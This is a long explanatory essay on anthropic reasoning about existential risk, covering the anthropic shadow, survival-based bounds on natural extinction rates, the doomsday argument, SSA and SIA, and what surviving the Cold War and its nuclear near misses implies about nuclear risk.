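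### A bound from 200,000 years of human survival

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses a shorter record to cover all natural causes of human extinction, including unknown ones. If the annual extinction rate is μ, the chance that humanity lasts at least t years is e^(−μt). The paper sets t to 200,000 years and compares each possible rate with a very low one of 1 in 100 million a year.

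An extinction rate of 1 in 87,000 a year makes 200,000 years of survival a tenth as probable as that low rate does, and a rate of 1 in 14,000 makes it a millionth as probable. They therefore consider a natural risk above 1 in 87,000 a year unlikely and one above 1 in 14,000 almost impossible. If we count the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, the first figure falls to 1 in 870,000.

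So far this takes survival at face value. To allow for observer selection, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that early humans had to develop something further, such as language or science, before they could study their own past. They then ask what record people would find, given that this development came before extinction. They try four models of its timing:

- It happens by chance in a single step, with the same probability every year.
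- It happens in a single step that becomes more likely over time, perhaps as the population grows.
- It needs several chance steps in sequence.
- It always takes a fixed number of years.

With a single step at a constant rate, the bias is small. Even if the step would normally take billions of years, the stricter bound rises from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, and the looser one changes by less than a factor of two.

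Suppose that extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and science would typically take a million. Nearly all human species would die out before developing science, and the few that succeeded would have done so unusually fast, after about 1,000 years on average. Our history, at 200,000 years, is 200 times longer. Its length can be evidence even if survival alone is not, because survivors are not certain to find such a long history behind them.

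The fixed-time model removes this evidence. If science always takes exactly 200,000 years, every species that develops it has survived at least that long, so a record of that length carries "zero information" about the extinction rate. Tegmark and Bostrom use a similar condition in the shorter version of their paper, which Thomas quotes. They say that survival cannot rule out frequent sterilisation *if* observers need at least 4.6 billion years to arise. The strong conclusion therefore needs an assumption about timing as well as the fact that extinct species keep no records.

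Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find it implausible that humans needed a fixed time to develop science. With an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million. (They give 1 in 200 million, which doesn't affect the argument.) Anyone who attributes our survival to such luck must think it even less likely that humans could have developed science within, say, 10,000 years. Developing it that quickly would be unusual, but it seems far too confident to put the odds against it at hundreds of millions to one.

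A long enough sequence of chance steps has almost the same effect as a fixed waiting time before observers appear. With 16 very unlikely steps, an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year would leave typical survivors with a record of about 190,000 years, close to ours. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this version too, because it makes an early arrival of observers almost impossible. They note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If the timing could vary that much between human communities, it was probably not fixed for the species. However, this evidence covers only some of the steps towards science, and nobody can rerun the others to see how much their timing could vary.

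Other species provide a better check, because our ability to study fossils didn't depend on the survival of most of them. The highest fossil-based estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. This rate is well within their bounds. They also doubt Ćirković and colleagues' suggestion that humanity may have barely survived Toba. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most other great apes show no sign of a population collapse at the time.

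### Technologies that humans invent

Neither bound covers risks from technologies that humans invent. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude nuclear annihilation, engineered microorganisms and nanotechnology. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' bounds apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, which rules out hydrogen bombs and superintelligence because our ancestors faced neither.

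Particle colliders are a partial exception because there is a natural record of cosmic-ray collisions. Tegmark and Bostrom use the Brookhaven safety report's figure of at least 1,000 natural events for every one in an accelerator. Dividing their limit of one disaster per billion years by 1,000 gives a limit of 1 in a trillion a year for accelerators. Nuclear weapons and AI have no natural equivalent with a record we could use.

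The two methods would also be hard to adapt to nuclear weapons, because both assume that observers in a dangerous world would appear early or not at all. People were already studying their past before they built nuclear weapons, so the danger of those weapons can't have affected when observers first appeared.

The natural bound is still useful for comparison. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take Kennedy's lower estimate of the chance of war in 1962, one in three, and suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone. That gives a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction that year, more than four times their strictest limit on the risk from all natural causes. Both inputs are guesses, but the example shows how a new technology could exceed the natural risk with no sign of it in the long human record.

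### The doomsday argument

People sometimes confuse this reasoning with the doomsday argument, which starts from a person's place in the order of human births. The physicist Brandon Carter first thought of the doomsday argument, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it in print. Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument* compares a future in which 200 billion humans will ever live with one in which 200 trillion will, and assumes that other evidence gives the shorter future a probability of 5%.

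Bostrom estimates that about 60 billion people have been born so far, while Sandberg estimates about 100 billion. Either way, you are among the first 200 billion. If you reason as if you were a random draw from all the humans who will ever live, the chance of having your exact place in the birth order is 1 in 200 billion in the short future and 1 in 200 trillion in the long one. Your place is therefore 1,000 times as likely in the short future, so the odds that humanity ends early rise from 5 to 95 to 5,000 to 95, or from a probability of 5% to about 98%.

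The survivor argument implies that our past survival shouldn't lower our estimate of extinction risk, but it gives no reason to raise an estimate based on other evidence. The doomsday argument does give a reason to raise it, and would do so even if we had a complete and unbiased record of past disasters. It also depends on people who are yet to be born, whereas the survivor argument concerns disasters that would have prevented us from being here. Someone can consistently accept either argument and reject the other.

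The doomsday argument uses the self-sampling assumption and includes future people among the observers. Its result disappears under the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which your existence is also evidence for worlds with more observers. As *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* explains, the long future contains 1,000 times as many people, so your existence favours it by a factor of 1,000. This cancels the effect of your place in the birth order and returns the probability of the short future to 5%.

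The self-indication assumption is also awkward, because people who rely on it alone strongly prefer any theory on which the universe is highly populated, as *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) notes. Bostrom thinks the doomsday argument fails, while Sandberg reports that there is no consensus on whether it does or why. Even if the argument works, it can't help us compare technologies, because it equally favours all futures with the same small number of births, whether a nuclear war, an AI or an asteroid causes the extinction.

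## Objections: whether survival is evidence after all

The survivor argument treats our survival as certain, however high the risk was. Thomas argues that this is a mistake. Our beliefs should depend on the evidence we have, and it doesn't matter in itself that we couldn't easily have had different evidence. We know that no past disaster ended life on Earth, and this is more probable if such disasters are rare, so it should make us think they are rare. Thomas accepts that there are past catastrophes we could never discover, but calls this anthropic shadow "essentially irrelevant to estimating risks".

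### From a coin to a supervolcano

Thomas uses a simplified version of the eruption example, with one person in each generation. Before each generation, a supervolcano erupts with probability P, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack belongs to the nth generation, where n is large. He knows Q, and the geological record shows him that life survived eruptions before a fraction f of the generations so far. Thomas thinks Jack should conclude that P is close to f, and argues for this by starting with an ordinary coin and changing one thing at a time.

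Jacob flips a coin many times to estimate its chance of landing heads. If that chance is p, the probability of any particular sequence of n flips in which a fraction f are heads is

p^(fn) × (1 − p)^(n − fn)

The observed result is most probable when p, the chance of heads, equals f, the observed frequency of heads. If Jacob gets 8 heads in 20 flips, that result is 1.5 times as probable with a 40% chance of heads as with a fair coin. If he gets 160 heads in 400 flips, it is about 3,100 times as probable. With enough flips, he should become confident that the chance is close to the frequency he observed, unless he had ruled that out from the start.

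Now suppose Jacob has a dog, Gemma, who barks with a known probability, 1 − Q, each time the coin lands heads. She stays silent throughout. Someone in the next room could take her silence as a sign that there were few heads, but Jacob has already counted them. If there were three heads and Q is 0.1, the probability of silence is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000, whether the coin is fair or heavily biased. So Gemma's silence gives Jacob no further evidence about the coin.

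An eruption corresponds to heads, and a fatal eruption to a bark. Thomas next imagines Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She studies the Earth and learns that eruptions occurred with frequency f and that none was fatal. Jill would have been alive to discover any fatal eruption, so she need not worry about observer selection. Like Jacob, she should conclude that P is close to f.

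Jack could not have discovered a fatal eruption. But he and Jill can share almost all their evidence, including the history of the Earth, the value of Q and the fact that both of them exist. The only difference is that each knows which of the two they are. Thomas argues that, given the evidence they share, the chance of being Jack is one half whatever the eruption rate is. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and Jack should trust the record if Jill should.

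One might object that Jack knows without looking that no eruption was fatal, while Jill has to find out. Thomas replies that Jack also has to find out, because he has to learn that there is an nth generation on Earth and that he belongs to it.

The argument also covers disasters that nobody could survive. If Q is zero, Jack will find no past eruptions and should conclude that P is close to zero. An estimate of exactly zero would probably be too low, but so would an estimate of zero for the chance of heads on a coin that had landed tails 1,000 times in a row. The rule of three gives a suitable upper bound in both cases.

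### What the factor of 5.5 leaves out

In the example from Ćirković and colleagues, P is 1/2 but survivors find eruptions in only 1/11 of past periods, which gives the factor of 5.5. Thomas accepts the arithmetic, but it gives the frequency survivors should expect to find if they already know that P is 1/2. Jack instead knows the frequency and wants to estimate P.

Thomas argues that long survival is evidence of a low eruption rate. He also argues that, once we take survival as given, the observed frequency is evidence that the true rate is higher than observed. In his view these two effects cancel, so the record as a whole supports a rate close to the observed one.

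To see how they cancel, suppose there are 100,000 volcanic planets, where P is 1/2, and 100,000 quiet ones, where P is 1/11. On both kinds, life survives one eruption in ten. The table shows how many planets are still inhabited after 11 periods, and how many of those have had exactly one eruption, a frequency of 1/11.

| Kind of planet | At the start | Still inhabited | Inhabited, with one past eruption |
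|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanic (P = 1/2) | 100,000 | 139 | 54 |
| Quiet (P = 1/11) | 100,000 | 39,100 | 3,855 |

Among inhabited planets, 39% of the volcanic ones and 10% of the quiet ones have had one eruption, so a single past eruption favours the volcanic kind by a factor of about four. But quiet planets are about 280 times as likely to be inhabited. Someone whose planet has had one eruption is therefore about 72 times as likely to be on a quiet planet as on a volcanic one.

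We get the same ratio, 72 to 1, if we ignore survival. Exactly one eruption in 11 periods happens on 39% of all quiet planets and 0.54% of all volcanic ones. Thomas compares the mistake of leaving out survival to base-rate neglect, as when a patient trusts a reassuring test result without considering how likely the disease was beforehand.

The observed frequency is a reliable guide to P only when the record is long. A P of 1/5 would make one eruption in 11 periods about 60% as likely as a P of 1/11 would, so Jack's starting view would still matter a good deal. But Jacob would be just as unsure after 11 flips of a coin.

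### The causal form of the objection

Toby Crisford had already made a shorter version of the argument in a comment on the forum post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*. The post argues that false prophecies of doom shouldn't reassure us, because people can only notice that a prophecy was false if they survive. "For all we know," its author writes, "doomsday preachers may be great at their job." Crisford replied with a diagram of what causes what:

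rate of catastrophes → catastrophes that happen → our existence

The rate of catastrophes affects whether we exist only through the catastrophes that actually happen. Once we know which ones happened, our existence is no further evidence about the rate. Similarly, wet pavement is evidence that it rained, but once you know it rained, the pavement is no further evidence about how likely rain was.

In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Crisford imagines a planet where catastrophes kill nobody, but each has some chance of turning the sky permanently from blue to green. People whose sky is still blue can ignore its colour when they estimate how often catastrophes happen. On average, they will have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate implies, but the upward correction for this is exactly cancelled because a blue sky is also more likely if catastrophes are rare.

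In the post on failed apocalypses, the reply to a similar example was that people can observe either colour, whereas nobody can observe their own non-existence. Crisford agreed that this was a difference but couldn't see why it should change the answer. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock, 2025) also argues that this kind of selection reasoning applies to any set of things that might or might not be selected, not just to observers.

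The causal argument assumes that we know which catastrophes happened. If some eruptions left no trace, our existence would be evidence for a lower rate of eruptions, because we are more likely to exist if there were few of these unknown eruptions. The diagram also assumes that the rate is connected with our existence only through the catastrophes themselves. If life needed a geologically active planet, our existence would be some evidence for frequent eruptions.

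### The fishing net and the firing squad

Defenders of the survivor argument can point to cases where selection clearly blocks an inference. For example, if Sarah fishes with a net with six-inch holes, she can't learn anything about smaller fish from her catch.

The philosopher Elliott Sober used examples like this to explain when selection blocks an inference. When we compare two hypotheses, we have to consider how we made the observation. If the method was bound to give the same result under both, the likelihood ratio is 1. Sober applied this to the argument that the constants of physics are so well suited to life that someone must have designed the universe. We could only observe constants that permit life, so in his view observing them supports neither design nor chance, and the survivor argument has the same form.

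John Leslie's firing squad example suggests that survival can be evidence. Fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. The prisoner should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he would not be alive to think about it if they had hit him. If each marksman had a 1 in 10 chance of missing by accident, the chance that all fifty would do so is 1 in 10^50. Even if the prisoner had thought the chance of a fake execution was one in a million, he should now be almost certain that it was fake.

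Sober first argued that a bystander could use the prisoner's survival to compare the two explanations, but that selection prevented the prisoner from doing the same. Jonathan Weisberg objected in *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) that this view would force Sober to reject inferences that are "patently correct". Weisberg thinks Sober was confused about which facts a person should treat as background when comparing hypotheses. If the prisoner treats his survival as background, it can't count as evidence for anything.

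Sober later accepted the prisoner's inference but still rejected the argument for design. The prisoner was alive before the shots and could have asked then how likely he was to survive them, whereas nobody was alive before the constants of physics had their values. On this view, people can learn from surviving a danger that arose during their own lives, but it is less clear that they can learn from disasters their ancestors escaped. This would have the odd result that a woman and her granddaughter could agree on every historical fact yet have to draw different conclusions about a danger the woman lived through before her granddaughter was born.

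Thomas argues that even the fishing net example doesn't show that selection by itself blocks an inference. Suppose Sarah knows that someone carefully designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The six-inch holes are then strong evidence that there are no small fish. She still couldn't have caught a small fish, but now, unlike in the original story, the size of the holes depends on what is in the pond. Jack's case is like the designed net, because whether there is an nth generation depends on how often eruptions happen.

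Thomas makes the same point about diet. Suppose David looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them died of a heart attack before the age of 100, but this is hardly evidence for the diet, because he would probably have found ten such people even if it were unhealthy. If he had instead picked ten people at random when they were young and all of them had lived to 100, that would be good evidence. He ends up with ten centenarians either way, but only in the first case did he choose them because they had survived. Our own survival is more like the second case, because nobody chose our planet for having survivors.

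### Whether we can take our existence for granted

Supporters and critics of the survivor argument disagree about whether our existence is part of the evidence. Supporters have to take our existence as given before considering the record, so the probability that we exist is 1 whatever the rate of catastrophe. Critics treat our existence as something that might not have happened, and was less likely if catastrophes were common.

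Crisford tests the view that survival is no evidence with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, fire it at yourself and survive. If your survival is no evidence, you still have no idea which gun you are holding, so you should be equally happy to keep it or switch for a second round. But keeping the same gun gives you about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while switching gives you only about 1 in 1,000, because it guarantees one shot with the dangerous gun.

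Jonas Moss, who defended the survivor argument in the comments, first replied that intuition is a poor guide to probability and that the survivor learns nothing. Moss gave up that position after Crisford added the choice between keeping the gun and switching. Moss now thought it looked incoherent to treat existence as certain when learning from the past but not when deciding what to do next. Moss was still "uncomfortable pretending we could have observed non-existence", but the argument about the guns requires only that death was a possible outcome, not that anyone could have observed it.

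Will Howard raised a similar objection to Thomas. Each round, someone draws a ball from a jar and puts it back, and a red ball means extinction. After many rounds, the survivors have to choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% chance of extinction. Howard worried that because survivors had never seen a red ball, they would always think the jar was safe and choose to draw again, even from a dangerous jar.

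To see whether this would be a mistake, suppose 1,000 players have jars with 20% red balls and another 1,000 have jars with 1%, and nobody knows which kind they have. After ten rounds, about 107 of the first group and 904 of the second survive. If all the survivors draw again, about 30 of them die. If they all take the fixed risk, about 101 die. Drawing again is the wrong choice for the survivors with dangerous jars, but there are few of them, so it is the better policy overall. Howard simulated his version of the game, found that ordinary Bayesian reasoning gave the best strategy, and withdrew the objection.

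Survival does not always give survivors a reason to feel safe. A player who knew from the start that 20% of the balls were red would learn nothing from ten safe draws, because survival can only shift probability between possibilities that the player has not already ruled out.

### The two bounds reconsidered

If existence is evidence, the bounds that earlier authors designed to avoid observer selection corrected for a bias that wasn't there. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that 200,000 years of human survival would carry no information if science always took exactly that long to develop. Thomas points out that their calculation assumes from the start that humans survived long enough to develop science, and measures only what the record adds to that assumption. If science always takes 200,000 years, the record adds nothing because the assumption already includes all 200,000 years of survival.

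Thomas would calculate the chance of everything we know, which is that humanity has lasted at least 200,000 years and has developed science by now. This chance is the product of two factors:

(chance of lasting 200,000 years) × (chance of having developed science by then, given that humanity lasted)

For the natural risks that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider, the second factor doesn't depend on the extinction rate, so it doesn't affect comparisons between rates, and we can use the survival record as it stands. Their original limits on the extinction rate hold no matter how long science takes to develop.

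Snyder-Beattie and colleagues corrected the estimate because any human observers would necessarily find a long past. Thomas replies that we have to discover this necessity through evolutionary biology, geology and history. If we learn that observers take a long time to develop, and we know that we are observers, we can infer that humanity avoided extinction for a long time, which is good evidence of a low extinction rate.

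Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's late formation instead of its survival, and at the 5% level ruled out an average time between sterilising events of less than 2.5 billion years. Thomas would simply use our region of space's survival for the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. If the average time between events is τ billion years, the chance of surviving that long is e^(−13.7/τ), which falls below 5% when τ is less than about 4.5, so the simpler method gives a stricter limit.

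### Self-sampling and self-indication

The dispute also depends on how we should treat self-locating evidence, which is evidence about who, where or when you are. The two best-known approaches are the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA), which Jessica Taylor describes as procedures in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*. Under SSA, you pick a universe from those that have observers, in proportion to its prior probability, and then pick one of its observers at random. Under SIA, you follow the same steps but first multiply each universe's prior probability by its number of observers.

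Taylor had expected SSA to support the survivor argument, at least in a universe with only one inhabited world, but found in a Cold War example that the argument fails under both assumptions. The commenter Trammell gives a simpler case in the discussion of Thomas's paper. The world lasts one or two periods, with one person in each. The risk of extinction after the first period is either 1/2 or 1/10, and both are equally plausible. You find yourself in the second period.

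Under SSA, a risk of 1/2 gives a 1/2 chance that there is a second period and then a 1/2 chance that you are the person in it, or 1/4 overall. A risk of 1/10 gives 9/10 × 1/2, or 9/20. The odds are therefore 5 to 9, and the probability of the higher risk falls from 50% to 36%. Under SIA, worlds with two people count double, which cancels the 1/2 chance of being the second person. The odds are then 1/2 to 9/10, which is also 5 to 9. An outside observer using Bayes' rule would get the same answer.

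SSA and SIA can give different answers when there is more than one planet. Lukas Finnveden adds a second planet with the same unknown risk and finds that SSA gives 38.5%, while SIA still gives 36%. If there are a great many such planets, some people will reach the second period whatever the risk, but they make up a third of all observers if the risk is 1/2 and 47% if it is 1/10. Under SSA, being one of them is therefore still evidence of the lower risk.

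| How you reason | Chance that the risk is 1/2, after surviving |
|---|---|
| SIA, any number of planets | 36% |
| SSA, one planet | 36% |
| SSA, two planets | 39% |
| SSA, very many planets | 41% |
| SSA, very many planets, counting only second-period observers | 50% |

Only the last row supports the strong form of the survivor argument, in which survival doesn't change the estimate at all. In that row, you treat yourself as a random draw from only the people in the second period. Everyone in that group has survived, so your survival is not evidence about the risk. Philosophers call the group of observers you might have been a reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose it.

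Trammell didn't know of anyone who had argued for such a narrow group, and Finnveden called it "pretty wild". The group is also hard to define outside a simple model. Crisford asks whether it should be observers 4.5 billion years into their planet's history, or observers 100,000 years after their species developed language. Bostrom, who co-wrote *Anthropic Shadow*, has argued elsewhere that conclusions of this kind are scientifically respectable only if they don't depend much on the choice of group, and he rejects the doomsday argument for failing that test. Crisford thinks the survivor argument fails it too.

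Brewer and colleagues propose a different method: multiplying the chance that someone with exactly your memories exists by the chance of picking that person from all observers. They compare it to running a simulation that returns the details of one randomly chosen inhabitant, or reports that there were none. Because the simulated world can be empty, the method doesn't treat existence as guaranteed. They also argue that the choice of reference class makes no real difference if the class is large enough for the question. Their paper isn't a reply to Thomas, but in Trammell's example their formula gives 36% for one planet and 41% for very many, the same as SSA with all observers included.

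Thomas assumes that if Jill knew the chance of an eruption, she should use it as her probability, just as Jacob would with a coin. One could reject this premise and instead apply known chances to someone who doesn't yet know who they are. Suppose that person thinks the world may contain 10 people or 100. Learning "I am Jacob" then favours the smaller world by a factor of 10, since there were fewer people he could have been. Fatal eruptions reduce the number of people who ever live, so learning "I am Jill" could raise her estimate of the eruption rate above the observed frequency. Thomas thinks our ordinary use of chances shouldn't depend on what someone in such a strange position ought to believe.

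Rejecting this premise would bring back a form of the doomsday argument, but it wouldn't make the survivor argument work. Finnveden notes that Jack and Jill should still agree under SSA, provided they use the same reference class and it treats them alike. So if Jack should raise his estimate of the risk, Jill should too, even though a fatal eruption on Earth would not have prevented her from existing.

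The narrow reference class also matters only if the unknown risk is the same on every planet. If half of a large number of planets have a risk of 1/2 and the rest have a risk of 1/10, then 36% of second-period observers live on the riskier kind. Someone who counts only those observers should still conclude that their planet is probably one of the safer ones. The problem therefore remains for a universal hazard such as vacuum decay, but not for hazards whose risk varies between planets, as the risk from supervolcanoes presumably does.

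Alexander asked how Thomas's view could fit with the usual explanation of why we live on a habitable planet. Under that explanation, even if 99.9% of planets can't support life, it's no coincidence that ours can, because we couldn't have found ourselves on any of the others. Trammell answered that the Earth's long record is evidence that the Earth is hospitable, both in its atmosphere and in how rarely supervolcanoes erupt, but that observer selection stops us from inferring that other planets are hospitable too.

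## What surviving the Cold War shows

If survival is evidence, as Thomas argues, then surviving the Cold War should lower our estimate of nuclear risk. Many people resist this conclusion. A popular version of the survivor argument is based on a list of 42 nuclear close calls, from the Korean War to the invasion of Ukraine, and 57 laboratory accidents. According to this argument, we can learn almost nothing from having survived them all, because the world would look the same to us whether the odds of getting this far had been one in a hundred or one in a trillion.

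One objection is that none of these incidents could have killed everyone. A false alarm might have started a war, but even an all-out war would probably have left survivors. Defenders of the argument answer that such a war would still have left fewer people to look back on it. The argument fails even when the danger is extinction, and that case is discussed first.

### Taylor's calculation

Jessica Taylor's Cold War example has a single inhabited world. It may or may not go through a cold war, and its latent risk may be high or low, with all four combinations equally likely. A cold war has a 99% chance of killing everyone if the latent risk is high and a 10% chance if it is low. A billion people live before the time of the possible cold war, and another billion live afterwards unless a cold war has killed everyone.

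You find yourself alive after a cold war. Under SSA, the probability of a high-risk world that goes through a cold war and survives is 1/4 × 1%, and the probability of a low-risk world that does so is 1/4 × 90%. Half the people in either world live after the cold war, so this factor cancels. The odds are therefore 90 to 1 in favour of low risk, and the probability of high risk falls from 50% to 1.1%.

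Under SIA, a world that goes extinct counts half as much as one that survives, because only half as many people ever live in it. Before you know when you live, the probability of the high risk is therefore 43.6%, not 50%. But once you know you live after a cold war, every world that is still possible contains two billion people, so the odds are again 90 to 1. Raising the later population to five billion makes no difference, since it raises both sides of the odds equally. More generally, Taylor shows that in a one-world example like this, SSA and SIA can disagree only when the worlds you haven't ruled out have different populations.

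In *Anthropics made easy?*, Armstrong gives a plausible explanation for why people get this wrong. They notice that anyone discussing the Cold War must have survived it, and mistake this for an answer to how safe it was. Armstrong had only recently noticed the difference himself, and five of the seven people he asked at or around an effective altruism conference answered incorrectly.

### Eighty-one years at realistic rates

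The ratio is 90 to 1 because Taylor chose hypotheses that are much further apart than most serious estimates of nuclear risk. The table uses more realistic annual rates of large nuclear war.

| Annual rate | Chance of 81 years without a large war | Support for 0.1% over this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 1 |
| 0.5% | 67% | 1.4 |
| 1% | 44% | 2.1 |
| 2% | 19% | 4.7 |
| 5% | 1.6% | 59 |
| 10% | 0.02% | 4,700 |

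Someone who initially thought rates of 0.1% and 2% equally likely should now give the higher rate a probability of about 17%. The record is modest evidence against the higher rate, but it does not settle the question. It hardly helps to choose between 0.1% and 0.5%.

In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, the Stanford engineer Hellman (2020) argues partly from survival that the risk of full-scale nuclear war is roughly 1% a year. He rejects 10% because 60 years without such a war would then have taken extreme luck, and 0.1% because current policies could then continue for about 1,000 years before one occurred. Most of the thousand or so people he has informally polled agree with both limits. But only the upper limit comes from the historical record. Sixty years without such a war are 1.7 times as likely at 0.1% as at 1%, so the lower limit depends entirely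 on how dangerous Hellman thinks past crises were.

*What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren, 2018) puts the expected probability of nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50%, counting three routes to war: a crisis, an accident or misperception, and a conventional war that escalates. The absence of such a war does little to discredit this estimate. A 50% probability spread evenly over 66 years is only about 1% a year, and it leaves an even chance of peace for the whole period.

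How much people should change their estimate of the risk also depends on how sure of it they were. Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, imagines someone in 1962 who expects a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis in 4% of years and gives each crisis a 25% chance of ending in nuclear war, or 1% a year overall. After 62 years without nuclear war, someone who had thought the rate could be anything from 0% to about 5% should lower that estimate to 0.64%, while someone who had been almost certain of 1% should lower it only to 0.99%.

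Dynomight thinks people are really arguing about this difference in confidence, rather than the possibility of non-existence. Dynomight prefers the less confident starting view, because the politics behind a nuclear war are too complicated for anyone to be sure that the probability is 1%. That seems right, and it means that the peace should count as some evidence that the risk was lower.

### Wars that leave survivors

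So far we have treated peace as ordinary evidence in these figures. Ćirković instead models the survivor argument by comparing the true chance of a disaster with the share of survivors' histories that contain one. The difference between the two depends on how lethal the disaster is.

Suppose 10,000 worlds each have a 1% chance of a large nuclear war, and 100 of them have one. If 99% of such wars leave survivors, people remain on 9,999 worlds, 99 of which have had a war. People on those 9,999 worlds would observe a rate of 0.99% instead of the true 1%, so the selection factor is about 1.01. If only a tenth of the wars leave survivors, the factor is about 9.9.

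Published estimates of lethality are much closer to the first case. Even the 6.9% lethality by 2100 implied by the nuclear experts' medians in the 2022 forecasting tournament would leave a factor of at most 1.07. Almost any large nuclear war of the past 80 years would have left somebody to record it, so the absence of one is evidence about the rate of war in nearly the same way as the historical record of earthquakes is evidence about their rate.

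The world could have gone 81 years without a large nuclear war whether such a war would kill one person in ten or everyone. If leaders knew it would kill everyone, they might even be less likely to start one. Surviving the Cold War is therefore modest evidence that large nuclear wars are rare, but hardly any evidence that people would survive one.

### Fewer people to look back

Defenders of the survivor argument can accept all this and still point out that a war would have reduced the number of observers. According to *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013), we oversample peaceful outcomes by the ratio of today's population to the population a war would have left. The smaller that ratio, the more the peace counts as evidence for mutually assured destruction (MAD), the doctrine that neither superpower would attack because both would be ruined.

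*Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, a paper by an undergraduate philosopher, develops this reply most fully. It imagines two islands with 20 people each. A volcano on one of them kills ten. Half of the islands have had an eruption, but only a third of the islanders live on one that has. In general, if an event happens in a share X of worlds, and the average population is A where it happens and B where it doesn't, the share of people with the event in their past is

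AX/(AX + B(1 − X))

The paper assumes that many worlds exist and that a nuclear war would cut a world's population by 95%. If half the worlds have had such a war, about 95% of the people alive in the 2020s live in worlds that haven't. Most people would still live in peaceful worlds until more than 95% had been through a war. The author concludes that we should expect to see peace even if the danger was very high.

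The arithmetic is correct, but peace may still be evidence. Its strength depends on how much more likely our observations are at one rate than at another, which depends on whom we count. The table compares rates of 0.1% and 2% a year, using the paper's figure of a 95% loss of population.

| How you reason | Support for 0.1% over 2% |
|---|---|
| One world, SSA or SIA | 4.7 |
| Many worlds, SIA | 4.7 |
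| Many worlds, SSA, counting everyone who has lived | 4.5 |
| Many worlds, SSA, counting only people alive now | 1.2 |

(The third row assumes that about 90 billion people had already lived and died in every world.)

In the last row, a 2% rate leaves only 19% of worlds at peace, but those worlds contain 83% of the people alive now. At a 0.1% rate, the peaceful worlds contain 99.6%. These shares are so similar that observing peace hardly helps us choose between the two rates. The survivor argument depended earlier on the same narrow reference class, people alive now, and that class is just as hard to justify here. Some defenders narrow it further, to people who think about observer selection, arguing that a war would have destroyed the university cities where they live. That brings the ratio of the shares even closer to 1, but someone who can choose the reference class so freely can get almost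 any answer.

*Nuclear Fine-Tuning* does consider people from other times. If nuclear war had killed 95% of people in 95% of worlds, the average world would hold 0.78 billion people in 2020, not far below the one billion alive in 1820, so the author thinks living now would be unsurprising. But if only 5% of worlds had been through such a war, the average would be about 7.6 billion. We are therefore much more likely to find ourselves in the 2020s, among eight billion others, if the risk was low.

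Michael Vassar suggested to Taylor that if survivors of a nuclear war usually rebuild, most people in a dangerous world would live after its first such war, perhaps centuries after. Under the survivor argument, we should then expect to find the remains of an old nuclear war, and we haven't found any.

*Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* objects to using our existence as an explanation. King George VI had five siblings. Nobody with exactly that knowledge could exist in a world where he had six, yet it would be silly to say that our existence explains the size of his family. A natural reply is that nuclear wars, unlike royal siblings, affect how many people are alive. The article answers that the two world wars also set civilisation back, and they happened anyway. This answer is weaker than it sounds, because those wars killed only a few per cent of humanity, so observer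 selection would barely have reduced our chance of finding them in our past.

A comment on the article puts the objection better. Martian historians who asked how humans avoided blowing up the Earth would want an explanation such as deterrence, safeguards or luck, and people on Earth who ask the same question should get the same answer.

### What near misses add

Historians have drawn opposite conclusions from the same near misses. Pelopidas, in *Too Close for Comfort*, concludes from declassified documents and interviews that the world has been lucky. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, reviews dozens of alleged crises and technical incidents and finds that the people in charge were nearly always prudent and that none of the incidents came very close to war. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, compile 60 incidents but do not calculate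 a probability from them, because experts disagree about how close each one came to war.

Even Kennedy's advisers disagreed about the risk of a nuclear exchange over Cuba. Hellman quotes Douglas Dillon, who saw no real risk, and McGeorge Bundy, who put it at one in 100. Robert McNamara remembered thinking he might not live out the week. Accounts of the Soviet submarine also conflict. Baum and colleagues cite some in which Arkhipov stopped the captain, Savitsky, from firing, and others in which he helped to calm Savitsky, who was never close to firing.

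We can test the more alarming readings of the 42 close calls against what happened. If each had carried an independent 25% chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war every time would have been about 1 in 177,000. At 1% each, it would have been 66%. The better explanation is that most of the incidents carried a risk much lower than 25%, because it requires less luck. The incidents weren't really independent, since seven of them date from 1962. The result also limits only the total danger across all the incidents. If three of them had a 25% chance of war and the rest almost none, the chance of avoiding war would still have been 42%.

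A single near miss can be evidence of danger or of safety, depending on how many safeguards failed. Suppose a system has four independent safeguards, and we don't know whether they are good (each fails 10% of the time) or poor (each fails 50% of the time). The probability that exactly three fail in an accident is 0.36% if they are good and 25% if they are poor, so such an accident favours poor safeguards by a factor of 69. An accident stopped by the first safeguard favours good ones by a factor of 90/50, or 1.8. About seven accidents stopped by the first safeguard would offset one in which three failed.

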